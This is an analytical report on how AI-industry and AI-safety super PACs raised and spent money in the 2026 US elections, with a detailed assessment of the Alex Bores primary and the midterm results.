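Filings also name the companies that a super PAC pays. In June 2026, for example, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed payments to Lantern Production Consultants LLC of $257,785 for digital advertising and $100,000 for television advertising for Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat. The same day, American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed two payments to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC for text messages and for producing and placing ads. The reports do not identify who made the ads or sent the messages.

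The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that favors stricter campaign finance rules, filed a complaint about these payments with the FEC on May 5, 2026. According to the center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big had made 96.8 percent of its disbursements to Lantern, and American Mission had made 94.4 percent of its own to Summit Ridge, for a total of more than $10 million. Lantern and Summit Ridge registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025 and listed mail centers as their locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

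The legal dispute is over whether the companies are genuine vendors. Campaign Legal Center argues that two new companies with no public presence could not have supplied such a wide range of services, and so must have passed the work to established firms. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* adds that neither company appears to operate at arm's length from the super PAC that pays it. If the companies are shells, the law required the super PACs to name the firms that did the work. The center suggests that those firms may have wanted to avoid controversy over AI, or to avoid angering one party by working for a network that also supports the other.

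The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). The center's evidence makes it hard to believe that Lantern and Summit Ridge did all the work themselves, but only the companies' records would show where the money went next. According to the Intercept's analysis, the total routed through new Delaware corporations had passed $30 million by late October. Leading the Future had not responded to the Intercept's request for comment.

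A ruling on the complaint may take years. In May 2026, NOTUS reported that the FEC had gone more than a year without the four commissioners it needs to open investigations or impose penalties. The complaint concerns the recipients of the money, not the donors to Leading the Future's super PACs, who are on file.

### Public First and its hidden donors

Public First presents the reverse difficulty, because most of the money reaches its super PACs through a nonprofit. Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network to counter Leading the Future. Carson also opposed the Great American AI Act's preemption clause as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The founders' nonprofit, Public First Action, has three affiliated super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the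 bipartisan Public First.

In October 2026, Citation Needed's tracker page *Public First* listed $12.9 million in fundraising and $23.3 million in independent expenditures for the three committees. The committees could not have spent so much more than they raised. Most of the discrepancy comes from Jobs and Democracy PAC, for which the tracker shows $2.9 million raised and $16 million spent. According to Axios, that committee received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC in the second quarter alone. The tracker's fundraising total evidently leaves out much of this money.

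More than half of the network's spending supported Bores. The rest supported candidates of both parties, occasionally including one Leading the Future also backed. Defending Our Values spent about $808,000 supporting Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, and American Mission paid for ads and text messages in the same race. Support from one AI network is therefore weak evidence of a candidate's position on preemption.

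The named donors mostly work in AI. Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May 2026, and five other Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million between them, including $400,000 from Jan Leike, who leads the company's alignment research. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000.

Public First Action itself has only one publicly known donor, Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Before the July gift, the nonprofit announced that it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic's first gift and the named donors to the super PACs account for roughly $25 million of that, so more than $50 million had no publicly known source.

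Some of this anonymous money has paid for election ads. Transformer calculated in spring 2026 that at least $5.5 million had passed from anonymous donors through the nonprofit to the super PACs. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in elections, so any money the nonprofit sent to a super PAC had to come from other donors. Second-quarter transfers brought the total to about $15 million by the end of June.

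Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Cohen defended the arrangement as "pretty standard", and nonprofits do often fund super PACs in Washington, but that doesn't help voters who want to know who paid for an ad. Leading the Future has the better record on disclosure, since its super PACs' FEC reports name the people behind nearly all their money. Build American AI also hides its donors, but when Transformer compared the groups, Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit sending money to super PACs.

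### Does Anthropic's condition matter?

In its July announcement, Anthropic wrote that both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at the federal, state or local level. But money is interchangeable, so a restricted gift can free up other money for elections. For example, a nonprofit might have $20 million from other donors and plan to spend half on education and half on elections. If it then receives another $20 million restricted to education, it can use the new gift for all its education work and spend the original $20 million on elections, doubling its election spending without breaking the donor's condition.

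The condition would limit Public First Action only if the group wanted to spend more on elections than its other donors had given, and by its own figures it was far from that point in mid-2026. Anthropic's gifts may even have raised the amount it could spend on elections, because a 501(c)(4) that spends more on education can also spend more on elections before they become its primary activity.

The condition still has some effect, because it guarantees that $40 million goes to something other than campaign ads. If Public First Action would have done little education work without Anthropic, the donation also frees up little of the group's other money for elections. Its public filings cannot establish what it would have spent otherwise. It declined to discuss its donors with Transformer, as a matter of general policy. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was promoting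 the public's call for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". That explains why the group spends on elections but does not show whether Anthropic's money allows it to spend more on them.

### Meta's separate spending

In August 2025, as Leading the Future launched, Meta announced that it would spend tens of millions of dollars through its own new super PAC in California, Moore reported. The PAC was to support candidates who favored lighter regulation of technology, especially AI. Committees that work on state elections generally report to state authorities, so a search of FEC filings can miss most of their spending.

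Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. That total includes money from both Anthropic and Andreessen, so it does not measure how much the industry spent in favor of preemption.

### Dissent inside OpenAI

Greg Brockman said he had given to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, but many people still associated the super PAC with OpenAI. Employees criticized his donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI employees were among the AI company staff who together gave more than $2 million to the opposing super PAC, Public First, in the second quarter of 2026. In July a group of them said they would pool more than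 $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that supports AI safety rules.

By then OpenAI had distanced itself from Leading the Future. In June it wrote on its blog that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later Brockman told employees in a Slack message that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only on September 30, at least three months later, when the *New York Times* reported it.

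Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the reversal. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credited the staff. Brockman's message supports that account, since he addressed it to employees and apologized for the effect on them. He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending decisions, which may have contributed. If the staff did change his mind, their objections cost Leading the Future about 125 times the amount they pledged to Guardrails Alliance.

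The loss left the network even more dependent on Andreessen and Horowitz, who have supplied two-thirds of the lead committee's contributions. On October 31, Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) described a group in decline. Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars in its accounts that month, so it was not holding back for lack of money.

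## Judging whether the spending worked: the Alex Bores primary and the 2026 midterms

Political spending can succeed in three ways. The preferred candidate may win, which is easy to check. The money may have caused the win, but showing this requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, since the candidate might have won anyway. The spending may also deter other lawmakers from proposing some bills, even if the preferred candidate loses.

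Most published scorecards cover only the first test. Citation Needed's *Elections*, for example, marks the industry's goal as achieved if a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. By that standard, Leading the Future succeeded in its most expensive campaign, against Alex Bores in New York. It is much less clear whether its money caused his defeat or scared anyone else.

### The campaign against Bores

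Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman from Manhattan's Upper East Side, co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025. He was running to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th District, which is so Democratic that the primary would effectively decide the seat.

The network's ads attacked Bores's past work at the data company Palantir more than his AI bill. This was odd, since The Texas Tribune (2026) lists Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the network's backers. It also suggests Leading the Future did not expect Democratic primary voters to punish a candidate for regulating AI.

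The race also gave voters little choice on AI policy. Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In one interview, Bores could not name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed.

Lasher won on June 23, 2026, with 41,940 votes (38.9 percent) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9 percent). Jack Schlossberg came third with 10.9 percent. Bores, Leading the Future's target, had lost, but Lasher held much the same views on AI. In his victory speech, Lasher told the big AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

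### What each side spent

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending for him range from $13 million to $19 million, mainly because they count different groups.

The lowest figure, roughly $13 million in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, covers only Public First's network. Campaign finance records support this figure. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, which leaves $13.1 million for Public First after subtracting Leading the Future's share. The $19 million in Rogelberg's article covers all the super PACs that backed Bores for his views on AI safety. The extra $6 million or so presumably came from groups outside Public First's network. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen also put millions behind Bores.

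In a later article, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reported a third figure, about $15 million, for Public First's spending in support of Bores. That total may include money spent by an allied group or reported in later filings, but $13.1 million fits the records better.

Rogelberg's headline figure of $27 million is the sum of the $19 million and Leading the Future's $8 million. It is a fair total for AI-related spending on Bores, but the headline wrongly attributes all of it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of the money came from other donors.

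A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Dividing each total by the relevant votes shows how expensive the race was:

| Spending | Amount | Votes | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.2 million | 107,890 cast in the primary | $76 |
| Public First, for Bores | $13.1 million | 37,637 for Bores | $348 |
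| All AI safety super PACs, for Bores | $19 million | 37,637 for Bores | $505 |
| Bloomberg-backed super PAC, for Lasher | $10 million | 41,940 for Lasher | $238 |

These ratios measure cost, not the ads' effect, because most of these people would have voted the same way without them. But the amounts do show that Bores was not an underfunded critic overwhelmed by AI industry money. Groups supporting him spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future spent attacking him. With Bloomberg's money included, outside spending was nearly even, at about $19 million for Bores and $18 million either against him or for Lasher.

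### Did the ads beat him?

Even a small effect from the ads could have decided the race. Bores lost by 4,303 votes, so he would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or 2 percent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. Ads also tend to matter more in primaries than in general elections, because voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. If Leading the Future's ads changed exactly 2,152 votes, it spent about $3,800 per vote.

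The best evidence for this reading is where Bores lost. Lasher won comfortably on the Upper West Side, his own base, but he also did well on the Upper East Side, where many observers expected Bores to win. Something weakened Bores among voters who already knew him, possibly the Palantir ads, but Bloomberg's spending for Lasher could have had the same effect.

Supporters of Bores argue instead that the attack nearly got him elected. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. The day before the primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support while under attack and that the crypto industry's strategy did not work for AI.

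Ten polls from February to May allow a partial check on both claims. Nearly all came from Democratic polling firms, and most had samples of 500 people or fewer.

| Poll, 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, February 4–9 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| Schoen Cooperman, February 22–25 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| Public Policy Polling, February 26–27 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
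| GQR, February 25–March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| Hart Research, March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| Honan Strategy Group, April 16–22 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| Hart Research, May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| Tavern Research, May 11–15 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| GQR, May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 20%, including other candidates |
| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
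| **Primary result, June 23** | **34.9%** | **38.9%** | **10.9%** | |

Bores gained support, but the polls don't show that the attacks caused it. None was taken before November 2025, when Leading the Future named him as a target. Three months after that, he was still at about 10 percent in most polls, so the initial publicity had not made him a front-runner. His later rise coincided with the attacks, but also with Public First's ads and heavy news coverage.

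Lasher, whom no AI network was attacking or promoting, rose at least as fast as Bores. Between Hart's two polls, Lasher gained six points and Bores gained two. GQR's polls put both men at 11 percent around the start of March and in the twenties by mid-May, though the second poll had no separate category for undecided voters, which inflates the change.

The polls don't show the ads destroying Bores's support either. In Emerson's poll five weeks before the primary, Lasher led Bores by two points with a third of voters undecided, and he won by four. The undecided voters seem to have split almost evenly between Lasher and Bores, and the two-point change is well within the poll's margin of error.

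The remaining explanation is that AI money had little effect on the result because Lasher was a strong candidate. Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul supported him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Lasher had been the expected winner, though some local observers considered Bores the front-runner. Nadler endorsed Lasher on February 9, according to Ballotpedia, but Lasher was at only 6 percent in a poll two weeks later. The endorsement may have mattered more once voters were paying attention.

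Lasher's record on AI probably helped him too. A voter who liked the RAISE Act could choose either man, so Bores could not easily use the attack on him as a reason to reject Lasher. The money supporting Bores also left him open to criticism, as Lasher and Schlossberg used Larsen's support to argue that Bores would be a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry.

Lasher's own strengths are enough to explain his four-point win, and the attack ads may have added to it. Whether AI money changed the result also depends on which groups' spending is excluded. Bores might well have won if Leading the Future had stayed out and Public First had still backed him. But Public First was founded to counter Leading the Future, and without either network Bores would have lacked his biggest source of support and much of his fame, so he might have done worse.

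Leading the Future did not claim the result as a victory. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this restraint as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the result. The group may equally have seen little to celebrate because the nominee was another RAISE Act sponsor.

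### Why win rates mislead

By the summer, both networks had won nearly all of their completed races. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had won ten of its eleven races, losing only Bores's.

These rates are weak evidence of influence because, as Kovacevich pointed out, AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. Most of Leading the Future's candidates had already won by the time Bores lost, yet NOTUS described his defeat as one of the group's first victories in a competitive election.

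The few close primaries are more informative. Leading the Future's one losing candidate was Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman trying to return to the House from Illinois. AI and crypto groups had mixed results in that state, where several open seats had led to unusually competitive primaries. Fortune (2026) reported that the groups' ads and fliers mentioned the two industries only occasionally and focused on opposing Trump and supporting liberal policies.

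Public First has a better claim to have changed the result in North Carolina, where Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won renomination with its support. In a race that close, even a small effect could have been decisive. But Foushee was the incumbent, so she might have won without the money.

A win like Chris Gober's in Texas is even harder to interpret. American Mission spent about $372,000 airing its "MAGA warrior" ad for him, according to The Texas Tribune, and he won the nomination. Even if the ad won him votes, that would not show voter support for the network's position on state AI laws.

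A super PAC's win rate can be misleading when it includes many safe races. The spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which Leading the Future modeled itself, claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to support losing candidates or oppose winning ones.

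White found the same pattern among crypto and AI super PACs together. Their candidates won every safe race, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. She calls Fairshake's approach a "back the winners" strategy, which inflates its win rate and rewards politicians who are loyal to the industry. Spending on safe seats may therefore earn the industry some goodwill, even though it does not change who sits in Congress.

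### The general election

The AI networks spent most of their money before the general election began. Sledge calculated that they put $50.7 million into primaries, 42 percent of it into the Bores race. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to general election races that independent raters considered uncertain.

Sledge published this analysis on October 29, so it doesn't cover the last days of the campaign. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny, and Stan reported a final total of about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the cycle. The final share for contested races was probably a little above 5 percent, since one Senate race in South Carolina took about 6 percent of that total.

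That race was Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive general election. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The nickname and the ballot measures suggest that Graham's association with data centers hurt her. But she was also a Republican in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Stan, in the closest races most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those Public First supported. Party therefore explains these losses better than the source of the AI money does.

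Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future did get a poor return on its spending, and Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn spending into victories. But Public First's own largest investment had failed in June, when Bores lost his primary. Kovacevich said the group had wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

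Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI systems that might take their jobs. That would explain why Leading the Future avoided contested races. It may also not have wanted to make enemies in whichever party took control of Congress.

Voters disliked AI but did not necessarily base their votes on it. An NBC News poll in March found that 57 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, even after rising more than any other. In July, Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

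### Did lawmakers become more cautious?

A super PAC can lose elections and still get what it wants if other politicians decide that regulating AI is not worth the risk. Before the New York primary, Molly White told NPR that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was "sending a message to other candidates" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

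According to Kovacevich, Leading the Future was warning politicians that it would target them if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to support them if they did. Bores's defeat weakened the promise somewhat, because $13 million had not been enough for him to win. It also made the warning more credible to any legislator who looked only at the result.

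The known examples mostly suggest that the spending has not deterred politicians from trying to regulate AI. In Utah, the White House pressured Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop his AI transparency bill. He criticized AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate and won. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he told Axios. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, and congressional Democrats were planning many AI bills for after the midterms. Axios concluded in June that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic".

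However, these examples come from politicians who spoke up. A legislator who decided not to introduce a bill, or removed its strictest provision before anyone saw it, would leave no public record. Fiefia also faced pressure from the White House, not an $8 million ad campaign like the one against Bores, so his success doesn't show how a legislator would respond to that kind of spending.

A better test would follow the state legislators who sponsored strong AI bills before November 2025 and compare what they proposed afterward with what similar legislators proposed in states where the networks spent nothing. Even then, some sponsors might have moderated their bills because of lobbying or a governor's objections.

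White argues that crypto super PACs have much of their influence in Congress because lawmakers fear them, and that their losses in November significantly reduced their dominance. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future, which had a shorter record of success to begin with. Bores himself said that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", but having lost, he had an obvious reason to see some benefit in it.

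OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as an admission of failure. The remark carries some weight because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been one of Leading the Future's largest donors. But Altman also had reason to distance OpenAI from the network, and news of Brockman's withdrawal had broken only days earlier. He spoke a month before the general election, so his remark reflected the primaries and the public backlash, not the losses in November.

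Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, more than twice what it spent against Bores. Legislators considering a strong AI bill can no longer assume that the network's opposition would make them lose an election, but it could still hurt their campaigns.
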